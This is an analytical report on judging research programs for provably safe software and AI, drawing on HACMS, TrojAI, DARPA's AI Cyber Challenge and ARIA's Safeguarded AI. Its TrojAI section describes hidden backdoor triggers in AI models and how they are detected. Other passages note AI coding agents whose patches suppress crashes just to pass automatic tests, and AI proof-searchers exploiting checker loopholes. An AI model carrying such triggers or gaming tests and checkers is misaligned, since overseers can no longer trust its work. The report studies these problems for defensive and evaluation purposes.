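Six weeks without a successful attack can't show that no attack would work. Only a proof could, and the HACMS proofs covered less than some descriptions of the program suggest. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) states that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", and that a proof that software does only what it should "implies someone cannot hack it". But for most of the rewritten code, the methods guaranteed only that the program would not crash or misuse memory, not that it would behave correctly.

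There was also no single proof that the whole vehicle was secure. seL4's developers proved properties of the kernel and of the way software divided the computer into compartments, but they describe the argument from those properties to the security of the whole system as informal. The Little Bird's networking code was ordinary C without a proof. The design allowed for this by encrypting messages, so a hacker who took over the network could disrupt them but not forge a command.

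HACMS also excluded several kinds of attack. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly, that attackers had no physical access and that nobody could break the encryption, and it did not try to prevent radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the program also left out apparently harmless commands that can make a drone fail. A verified system can accept a properly authenticated command, carry it out exactly as specified and still crash, if the people who wrote the specification didn't foresee the danger.

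Fisher and colleagues acknowledged these limits and warned that a proof is worthless if its assumptions are false or its guarantee is too weak for the purpose. DARPA had good reasons to focus on remote attacks, since they can hit many vehicles at once and physical attacks usually can't. But an evaluator should record HACMS as a success at stopping remote attacks that exploit software errors, which is a narrower claim than "unhackable".

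### From demonstration to use

HACMS made much slower progress outside the laboratory. In its last phase, researchers studied how its methods might help with ground robots, self-driving military trucks, shipboard control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study ended in a report, and some also included a working example. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs in their contracts, and that companies would learn to supply them and then make safer civilian products such as insulin pumps.

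The technology itself lasted well. seL4's developers released it as open source in 2014, and by 2018 it was in use in aerospace and internet-connected devices. CompCert became a commercial product. Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team reported that DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking conference, in August 2021 and that visitors failed to break into it. That result adds little to the earlier tests, because it concerns the same drone and a few days at a conference are a less demanding test than six weeks with the source code.

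Military adoption fell well short of what the program's managers had hoped. DARPA says that many of its formal-methods tools have moved to the armed forces for further development and operational use. But Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, describe the successes of the previous decade as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". All three work with DARPA, so they had no obvious reason to belittle its record, although they were arguing for wider use, and describing past use as limited helped their case. They also quote an Army general who recommends including formal methods in the requirements for new weapons from the start. Fisher and colleagues had hoped for something similar eight years earlier.

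In June 2025 the US Air Force agreed to apply the tools to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that the Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it posed fewer technical and cultural barriers than other aircraft. Success there would be encouraging, but the tools might work less well in harder cases. The project is due to take about two years and to measure how much money, time and expertise the tools require.

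DARPA still needed to measure this, even though seL4's developers had written in 2018 that their approach could secure systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. Their claim may be true for a team with their experience. But the drawbacks DARPA listed in 2025 included scarce expertise, a steep learning curve, unpolished tools and a large initial investment, much the same obstacles that Fisher and colleagues had described in 2017.

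Whether HACMS counts as a transition depends on when one evaluates it. The Potomac Institute's standard requires a product in service or in a major development program, and the case that HACMS met it was much weaker in 2020 than after the Reaper agreement. An evaluator who assessed the program three years after it ended might have recorded a brilliant demonstration with no large customer.

### Sabotaged AI models

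TrojAI is the best-documented of the completed programs on learned systems. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, announced it in 2019 and started the research in 2020. It concerned *trojans*, hidden behaviors that someone plants in an AI model. A model with a trojan works normally until it meets a particular trigger. For example, a system that looks for hostile network traffic might ignore any traffic that contains a certain pattern. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan, because testers don't know what the trigger is.

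The original goal was to detect whether a finished model contained a trojan. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to more kinds of AI and added the goal of removing trojans without damaging the model. Research teams submitted their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested them on models the teams had not seen and published the results on a leaderboard. This made it hard for a team to report only its best cases.

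*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes two main ways of finding trojans. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model, without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when clean and sabotaged examples are available for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off the hidden behavior. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the program's competitions, particularly as models grew.

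Neither method carried over easily from one kind of AI to another. A detector for image recognition often failed on language, and adapting it took substantial work. Removing trojans proved harder than detecting them. The teams could reduce the threat from a trojan they had found, but they couldn't be certain that the model was free of trojans afterward.

The program also found that AI models sometimes learn false shortcuts that work much like trojans, although nobody planted them. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this just as well. The discovery was useful for security because some of the same methods can find and fix these accidental flaws. But it makes a guarantee harder to define. A specification that forbids only planted behavior would miss the accidental shortcuts, while forbidding every exploitable shortcut would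 require a precise account of what the model should have learned.

Large language models became TrojAI's main concern only partway through the program. It could begin serious work on them after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, four years after the program was announced. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make the traditional detection methods obsolete. There are far too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

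TrojAI thus met its first goal for the smaller models of its early years, made partial progress on removal, and fell short on the models that now matter most. This verdict deserves some trust because the program's manager, evaluators and research teams wrote the report, and they might have preferred a more favorable one. Before the program ended, its manager credited it with "massive scientific impact", according to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*. Both judgments can be right, since a program can influence a field without solving the problem that prompted it.

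DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is less comparable to guaranteed-safety research. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes its goal as building AI systems whose decisions users could understand and "appropriately trust". The research therefore included psychology and display design as well as machine learning. An explanation can be clear and persuasive but wrong about how the system reached its decision, and no proof checker can determine whether a user's trust is appropriate. The program is relevant to how people might come to rely on AI, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can guarantee an AI system's behavior.

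### How far the comparison reaches

The results of HACMS and TrojAI fit the view that guarantees work for conventional software and are weaker for learned systems. But the programs also differed in other ways that could explain much of the difference in their results.

HACMS's researchers wrote software with proof in mind. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code because it is much easier to develop a program and its proof together. TrojAI did roughly what they advise against. It deliberately worked on finished models from outside suppliers, because many organizations use them, and had no control over their training. It also mainly sought good detectors rather than proofs. Its difficulties are strong evidence that inspecting a large finished model is hard, but weaker evidence about models trained from the start to be easy to verify.

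HACMS also did not attempt the hardest part of the plan for guaranteed-safe AI, which is to prove guarantees about the physical world, such as those a power grid controller needs. Its central proofs concerned memory, messages and permissions inside a computer, where the specification can be exact. They did not require a world model of wind, obstacles or other aircraft, and they did not establish that the helicopter would fly safely.

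This set of precedents probably makes success look more common than it is. HACMS is famous because it worked, and it had a verified kernel and compiler from the start. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that secure software from formal methods had been promised for decades but could not be delivered, yet the projects that fell short in those years seldom appear in lists of precedents. The evidence about learned systems comes almost entirely from TrojAI. At least two other DARPA programs belong in the comparison: Assured Autonomy, on machines with learned components, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), on inputs designed to fool AI. Their results could considerably change the overall assessment.

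Safeguarded AI's newer cybersecurity work, in which teams build verified software for a red team to attack, closely resembles HACMS, which ARIA cites as a demonstration that the approach can work. Neither HACMS nor TrojAI provides a successful precedent for the program's original plan for AI controllers with guarantees about the physical world. If the cybersecurity work followed the same course as HACMS, its software could withstand every attack in 2027 and still have no major military or industrial customer in 2035.

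## Which early milestones say something about the final result?

An early milestone is informative if programs that eventually succeed pass it much more often than programs that eventually fail. Solving problems the team has never seen and surviving an attack by outside experts usually meet that standard. Spending the budget and publishing papers usually don't, because programs that fail do those things too. An evaluator also has to decide which kind of success a milestone should predict. The attacks on HACMS's drone were a good guide to its technical quality but not to how soon the military would adopt the methods.

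### How agencies set milestones

At DARPA, milestones begin with the Heilmeier questions, which in paraphrase are:

- What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where do current methods fall short?
- What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
- Who would benefit from success, and by how much?
- What could go wrong?
- How much money and time does the work need?
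- Which exams, halfway through and at the end, will show whether it is succeeding?

DARPA and ARPA-E both ask for proposals that in effect answer these questions, according to *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of the National Academies' 2017 review of the energy agency. The question about exams is the most useful to an outside evaluator because the answer sets a standard before anyone knows the results.

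Some exams are *go/no-go milestones*, targets that a project must meet to keep its funding. Azoulay and colleagues recount that Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, used them more than his predecessors had and ended projects that missed them. Larry Jackel, who managed robotics programs under Tether, describes in *Program Management at DARPA* (Jackel, 2019) how he helped plan the field tests and took robots into mountains and deserts. He also warns that people who depend on a manager for money never contradict that manager, which is a good reason to have someone other than the manager grade the exam.

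ARPA-E reviews projects quarterly, while Safeguarded AI has used eight-week cycles. At each ARPA-E review, program directors rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed go/no-go milestones and may not recover.

Steven Chu told Grove that ARPA-E also asked which parts of a project would make the whole project fail if they didn't work, and wanted teams to work on those instead of just the easy parts. Otherwise, Chu said, researchers tend to do whatever is sure to work, to get a good progress report and keep their funding.

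To see why the order matters, suppose a project needs all four of its parts to work. Three have a 95% chance each and the fourth has a 15% chance, so the project has about a 13% chance of success. If the team finishes the three easy parts first, it can report that it is three-quarters done, but its chance of success has risen only to 15%. If it finishes the hard part first, the chance rises to 86%. If the team tries the hard part first and fails, the agency has paid for one part instead of four. For the power grid controller, the easy parts might be a modeling language, a proof checker and a demonstration on ten substations, and the hard part might be a proof for a network of a thousand.

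### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* measures how informative an early result is. It is the share of successful programs that get the result, divided by the share of failed programs that get it. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence of whether a program will succeed.

If 10 out of 100 programs will succeed, each has a 10% chance of succeeding before any milestone, which statisticians call the *prior*. The pass rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real programs.

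- **An easy milestone** is one that 90% of successes and 70% of failures pass. That makes 9 successes and 63 failures, so a program that passes has a 9 in 72 chance of succeeding, or 12.5%.
- **A hard milestone** is one that 60% of successes and 10% of failures pass. That makes 6 successes and 9 failures, so a program that passes has a 6 in 15 chance, or 40%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly. Convert the prior to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio:

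odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Meeting the easy milestone multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which gives 1 to 7. Meeting the hard one multiplies the original odds by 6, which gives 6 to 9.

Missing a milestone lowers a program's chance of success, to 3.6% if it misses the easy one and 4.7% if it misses the hard one. Easy milestones are therefore useful as warnings when missed, but passing them is only weak evidence that a program will succeed.

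Passing several easy tests is also weak evidence. Three passes would raise the estimate from 10% to only 19%, even if they were independent, and in practice they often overlap. For example, a team whose simulator makes its system look better than it is will pass every test that uses the simulator.

### Which kinds discriminate best

The table lists kinds of milestones from least to most informative. The order is a judgment, because there is hardly any data for calculating likelihood ratios. For instance, the Potomac Institute's figure for prototypes covers only successful products, so it gives just one of the two probabilities a likelihood ratio needs.

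| Milestone | Why a program that will fail may still pass | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Every funded program spends money | Very little |
| Papers | Teams can publish partial results | Other groups reproduce the result |
| Prototype | The team chooses the conditions | Someone fixes a realistic size and setting beforehand |
| Test on unseen cases | The cases may be easier than real ones | An outside body draws them from real use |
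| Independent attack | Attackers may lack time, access or skill | They get the source code and also attack the old system |
| Use by an outsider who pays | A subsidy or the funder's reputation may explain the purchase | The customer renews at full price |

Even an underspend is ambiguous, because it can mean that managers stopped weak projects or that good ones were late. ARIA spent £152.3m of the £183.9m it was allowed in 2025–26. It says it adjusts funding as evidence comes in and doesn't try to spend up to its limit.

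Payment ranks highest because a buyer who is wrong loses money, and because GAO found demand to be one of the two most important factors in transition. Payment matters even more for ARIA, which lacks DARPA's military buyers and, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25*, relies on scientific entrepreneurship to bring results to scale. But a good independent attack may be better evidence than a sale of whether a technical idea works, since companies do buy things that don't work.

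The most informative milestones tend to come last, but a program can bring some of them forward by making them smaller. For example, a grid operator that won't buy an unproven controller in the first year might still pay two of its engineers to try the verifier on old data, which is a smaller financial commitment.

### What ARPA-E's records show

ARPA-E let Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney study its internal project data, which covers the agency's first six years. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues, including Goldstein and Kearney, wrote that this was still the only quantitative study of an ARPA agency from the inside. The National Academies also used the data.

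ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%, although Chu remembers it keeping projects on "a very short leash". Gerbi, an ARPA-E official, later gave a much higher figure, quoted in *ARPA-E is quietly backing some of America's riskiest and most promising climate-saving tech*, an article on the website of the company Cadenza Innovation. Gerbi described a "rule of thirds", in which a third of projects succeed, a third are terminated and a third change their approach. The agency may have become stricter, or Gerbi may have used "terminated" more loosely. The 6% is the safer number for those years because it comes from records.

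The agency changed projects far more often than it ended them. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least a quarter of the periods measured. The true figures are probably higher, because staff sometimes edited a target in place, which left no trace in the database. Projects gained an average of half a year and $0.2m, and the average award was $2.3m.

Program directors rated 55% of project quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Ratings were fairly stable from one quarter to the next:

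| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The ratings predict much less over a year. If each rating depended only on the one before it, a project that is green today would have a 53% chance of being green four quarters later, about the same as the average for all quarters. A red project would have a 28% chance, so a red rating is still a real warning. The ratings also measure progress against milestones, not whether anyone later used the technology, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for final success from them.

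In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that ARPA-E's managers changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance, so they seem to have treated poor performance as more informative. Projects that had their time or budget cut also produced fewer short-term outputs, such as papers and patents, than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced output, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

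### A scored contest with prizes for later use

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, shows what a test on unseen cases can and can't establish. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, points out that an earlier DARPA contest used simplified programs on an artificial testbed. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws, most of them written for the contest so that AI models could not have seen them in training.

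Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws, compared with 86% in the final. Better technology explains only part of that improvement, because the organizers had also changed the rules and given the teams more freedom. For example, the semifinal gave a team no credit for a patch unless it had also proved that the flaw existed, which penalized systems that were better at repair than at discovery. Holding a semifinal let the organizers find this fault in the scoring and correct it before the final.

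In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the scores alongside the teams' code and logs, and concluded that most of the gap between teams came from how reliably their systems ran. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 after its system stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large program filled its disks. A low score could therefore result from a crash as well as from a lack of ability, though a high score did require ability.

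The flaws were also not especially hard to find. Fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63 in laboratory conditions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore tested readiness for use better than it tested scientific novelty. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, which also helped pay for the study, but these findings do little to favor the team.

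Automatic checks let many bad patches through. When Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two simpler coding agents, experts rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic test. Some of these patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the software did. Two of the more accurate systems in the contest still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The agents used a model from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but if a milestone is based only on automatic tests, work that merely passes them will always count as success.

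DARPA and its partner in the contest, the health research agency ARPA-H, tied some of the money to adoption. The top three teams won $8.5m for their performance in the final, and the agencies added $1.4m for putting the tools into software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security* (Sabin, 2025), they release the additional money in steps, as teams show that critical infrastructure organizations are using the tools. Adoption is closer to the outcome that matters than performance in the final, though the agencies offered about a sixth as much money for it. It is also weaker evidence than a sale, because the tools are free and the developers collect the prize, so a hospital might install one as a favor.

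### What ARIA measures

ARIA's interim signs of progress are capabilities, communities and capital. ARIA's *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025) defines capabilities as new discoveries, new approaches and first-of-a-kind demonstrations, which would be results. But the evidence it lists under that heading shows attention rather than results: other governments' interest in copying ARIA, a mention of one of its programs at a leading AI conference, and a prize for which another organization was still raising money. However, ARIA spent only £16.5m on research in the year to March 2025, so few projects could have had technical results to report.

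Under communities, the plan mentions people ARIA has recruited, such as Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who became scientific director of Safeguarded AI. His joining is some evidence that the idea was worth trying, but no evidence that it worked.

Money from investors is closer to an outside judgment. By March 2026, a training scheme for founders that ARIA supports had led to 26 companies, which had raised over £7.5m in total. That averages about £290,000 per company, at a stage when investors are deciding mostly on the basis of the founders.

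ARIA also set itself three objectives for 2025–26:

- **Launch funding calls for seven new programs, having met diversity targets while planning them.** It launched eight. Six met the target for gender and three the target for geography.
- **Set up processes and benchmarks for managing programs actively.** It introduced annual program evaluations and answered 96% of quarterly reports within 30 working days.
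- **Run the agency well as it grows.** It paid its research teams promptly and got a clean audit.

These are reasonable aims for a young agency, but they all measure activity, and ARIA could have met every one of them in a year when none of its science worked. The figure for quarterly reports is also less impressive than it looks, because 30 working days is six weeks, and a team could be almost halfway through the next quarter before it got an answer.

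ARIA's rules for individual projects are much better. Each project should have at least one major milestone a year, and ideally one for every critical risk. Milestones must be measurable, and ARIA says it won't accept conservative ones. These rules are close to Chu's advice, and Ilan Gur, who led ARIA when it wrote them, had been a program director at ARPA-E. ARIA's board already receives details of each program's most valuable milestones. If ARIA published how many critical-risk milestones each program had set, met, missed and rewritten, outsiders would learn far more than they can from counts of companies and funding calls.

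### How milestones mislead

The people who set a milestone usually want the project to pass it. ARPA-E partly counters this by letting program directors ask whether a target was ambitious enough after a team meets it, and make later targets harder. Directors can also lower, postpone or drop a target that a team misses. That is often the right way to run research, but passing a revised milestone is weaker evidence than passing the original. An evaluator therefore needs the original milestone and the date and reason for each change, but the National Academies found that ARPA-E did not systematically record the reasons.

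Teams also adapt to whatever earns points. The AI Cyber Challenge reduced a team's score if too many of its submissions were wrong, because otherwise teams would have gained by flooding the judges with submissions. Theori, which finished third, got only 32% of its patches right, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. It lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind second place.

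Honesty about failure is harder to build into a scoring rule. Chu said that ARPA-E did not hold a canceled project against its researchers the next time they applied. Researchers who believe this have less reason to hide bad news.

Missing a milestone can be good evidence that a program will fail and still be a bad reason to end it. If an agency ends every program that misses the hard milestone from the earlier example, it ends 85 out of 100. Of those, 81 would have failed anyway and 4 would have succeeded, so the agency loses 40% of its successes. Ending them all is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than the cost of finishing about 21 programs, and ARPA-style agencies exist on the theory that a success is worth much more.

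Some ARPA-E projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to full term. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso, who argued that strict termination rules suit incremental work, while exploring new ideas requires tolerance for failure and long time horizons. DARPA's experience under Tether is at least consistent with this. The share of its funding that went to academic researchers fell by half as go/no-go milestones spread, although Tether was also steering the agency toward nearer-term military work. Agencies rarely find out that they ended a project too early, because they never see what it would have produced.

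Outsiders should be equally careful about reading a termination as a technical failure. When the US Energy Department canceled more than $700m in grants that the Biden administration had awarded for battery and other factories, its spokesperson cited missed milestones and several economic objections. He didn't specify which milestones, according to E&E News' *DOE cancels more than $700M in battery, manufacturing projects*, so nobody can check that reason.

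### Should judgment wait a decade?

ARIA's leaders say that the agency works on a time frame of about a decade and that short-term results can't settle whether it has succeeded. Some historical evidence supports them. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes several technologies whose full impact took decades to appear, including the semiconductor that made efficient blue light possible and transformed lighting.

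But the blue light case also shows that an evaluator can check a technical target early. Researchers in the early 1990s already knew that an efficient blue light emitter would be transformational. They could not have predicted how many homes would use one, but anyone could have written down the technical target in advance and checked whether a device met it. A guaranteed-safety program can also set its target in advance by naming the system it will verify, the size of the problem and the people who will attack the result.

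People will also judge the programs before the final result is known. The British government announced in late 2025 that ARIA would get £1.2bn over the next four years, when its first research programs were little more than a year old. Ministers will decide on more money long before 2033, and program directors will decide within months which teams to keep. Both will rely on uninformative milestones if they have no better ones.

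## How can an outsider tell whether a safety guarantee is sound and useful?

A valid proof can still guarantee the wrong thing. An error in the world model, the specification or the trusted computing base can create far more risk than the proof removes, so an evaluator needs separate evidence about each.

### Questions to ask about a guarantee

In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build verified security software and described some example targets. One is an SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a computer from elsewhere. An outsider could question a guarantee about such a server as follows:

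- What property does the proof establish? Malformed messages can't corrupt the server's memory, and a session opens only after a valid login.
- Against which attacker? Someone who has not logged in but can send the server any data at all.
- Relative to which world model? The claim hardly needs one, because it has to hold for every possible message and every order of events.
- What does the proof take for granted? The encryption routines and the operating system's kernel, along with the hardware they run on.
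- Who has checked it? Anyone can run the proof checker, and an independent red team attacks the server.
- How large is the verified system? At a minimum, it is the code that reads messages and handles logins. A complete replacement for existing SSH servers is a stretch goal.

Even an excellent guarantee can be narrow. Someone who steals an administrator's password can log in without violating the guarantee. ARIA excludes phishing, badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical attacks from its claims for verified software. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of that cost.

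The trusted computing base also depends on which version of the program the proof describes. A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and compilers can introduce flaws. The proof checker may have faults too. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find and exploit any loophole that makes a checker accept an invalid proof, so it suggests a verified proof checker as another target.

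Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one a customer buys. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that every transistor matches the design in the proof, or that an online chatbot is the system its operator verified. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and is now a program director for Safeguarded AI, accepts that the signatures help only if the buyer can trust the hardware, so using them enlarges the trusted computing base.

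### A scale for models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, based on how much safety each approach would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgment of a group of people | Improvised tests |
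| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomized details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks recognize some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
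| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI wrote and people audited in every part | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
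| 8 | | | Known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The battery controller for the power grid would score 3 for its world model, 3 for its specification and 9 for its verifier. A chatbot that its developer had only tested might score 0, 1 and 2. Reporting the three scores separately is best, because a high verifier score can't make up for a low score elsewhere. For example, a program that improved its verifier from level 6 to level 9 but still relied on a black-box simulator would have a rigorous proof about a simulation that nobody understood.

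The levels describe the type of method, not how well a team applied it, so a careless expert audit still counts as level 3. A higher level can also be harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the right training can read a handwritten rule at level 3, but a specification at level 4 may depend on a neural network to classify what counts as a pedestrian. The scale also doesn't cover the threat model, the trusted computing base or the size of the system, so an evaluator has to ask about those separately.

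### When the assumptions may be wrong

Suppose harm has probability at most *p* when the world model and specification are right, and the chance that one of them is seriously wrong is *q*. In the worst case, a wrong model or specification always leads to harm. The total risk is then at most

(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*.

If *p* is 0.0001 and *q* is 0.05, the limit is 0.000095 + 0.05, or about 5.01%, and nearly all of it comes from *q*. A stronger proof that cut *p* to a tenth would lower the limit only to about 5.001%, while halving *q* would lower it to about 2.51%. The formula can also account for errors in the trusted computing base, which make *q* larger.

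The worst case is often too pessimistic, since a slightly wrong model may cause no harm. If only one error in a hundred led to harm, the total risk in this example would fall to about 0.06%, though *q* would still account for more than four-fifths of it. Backup systems and ordinary tests can reduce the harm that errors cause, so they remain useful even for a system with a proof.

Progress on *q* therefore has to be measured separately, because the usual evidence of progress in verification doesn't cover it. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models received 12,504 specifications and had to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Newer models would probably do better, but because the benchmark supplied the specifications, it doesn't measure how often AI or people write the right specification.

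In *Intent Formalization*, Microsoft researcher Lahiri (2026) calls checking specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user knows what the software is supposed to do. The paper recommends testing the specification before anyone writes the program. The tester collects inputs with their correct outputs and checks that the specification accepts all of them. The tester then makes the outputs wrong and counts how many the specification rejects.

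This can catch errors that experts miss. In one of Lahiri's examples, the AI model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, so a program that always returned an empty list could have had a valid proof certificate.

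More impressive work can have similar gaps. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how the team behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, used general-purpose AI to rewrite a widely used compression program. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always restores the original. This property is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would have it too. An outsider can look for such gaps by asking what the simplest program that meets the specification would do.

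Lahiri also reports that AI-written specifications caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java programs. GPT-4 wrote better specifications than earlier models, so the rate has probably risen. Concrete examples also help people judge whether code is correct. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time when a tool asked them to approve or reject sample results, compared with 40% without the tool. Teams that publish a specification could include such examples, particularly of cases where a reader might expect a different result.

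ARIA's cybersecurity projects should provide some direct evidence about *q*. Up to six teams are each due to finish one target every eight weeks from September 2026 to November 2027, for a total of at most 48. If reviewers found no serious error in any of the 48 specifications, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 30,000 specifications without an error to show that *q* was as low as the example's *p* of 0.0001. Counting errors can therefore reveal a bad process fairly quickly, but it can't establish probabilities as small as those in proofs.

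### What outsiders can check at ARIA

ARIA will consider nine criteria when it judges its cybersecurity projects. It requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, which gives outsiders much more to work with than most research programs do. But outsiders can fully assess only one of the nine criteria from those documents.

| ARIA's criterion | What published specifications and proofs show | What else an outsider needs |
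|---|---|---|
| Importance of the target | What the component does | How widely it is used, and what depends on it |
| Precise and complete specification | Its precision, and some gaps | Examples from people who know the system |
| Realistic threat model | The attacker the team assumed | Records of real attacks |
| Strong, machine-checkable claim | All of it | A proof checker they trust |
| Clear limits and assumptions | Most of them | Details of hardware and other unverified parts |
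| Performance under attack | Nothing | The red team's reports |
| How much AI helped | Very little | Records of labor and computing, and a comparison without AI |
| Practicality, speed and upkeep | Very little | The working software |
| Credible path to adoption | Nothing | Commitments from users |

ARIA calls adoption the program's "ultimate test of success", but the list has no weights or passing scores, so two evaluators could agree on every entry and still reach different verdicts.

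Teams keep ownership of the software they build, and the publication rule doesn't mention that software. This could limit what outsiders can verify. A proof about a program normally has to refer to the program's code, so a team that kept the code secret would have to explain what its published proof was about. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the product on sale came from the verified code.

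The red team's reports will be especially important because the team tests the assumptions as well as the proof. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may leave out real attacks and that the trusted computing base may fail in use. The red team can watch the builders throughout each cycle, but it has only one week to attack, compared with six in HACMS, and may have to attack up to five systems in that week. AI tools may make up for some of the lost time. No organization can be both builder and attacker, though ARIA pays both. ARIA wants the reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record. If they were all published, including those on successful attacks, outsiders could judge a criterion they otherwise have to take on trust.

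### Can anyone prove safety in the real world?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that building AI to meet provable requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Dickson replied that proofs won't provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. Their dispute is partly substantive and partly a misunderstanding. Dickson thought that proponents were promising a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm.

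#### Incomplete physical models

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Dickson adds that no maker of self-driving cars has a proof that its cars won't crash, though all of them have strong reasons to want one.

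Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete without being wrong if it gives ranges instead of exact values, as the grid model does where records of demand are poor. Using ranges also answers Dickson's objection that nobody can exactly measure the starting state of a complicated system.

Ammann's reply is logically correct, but the resulting guarantee may still be too loose to use. In a comment on the reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

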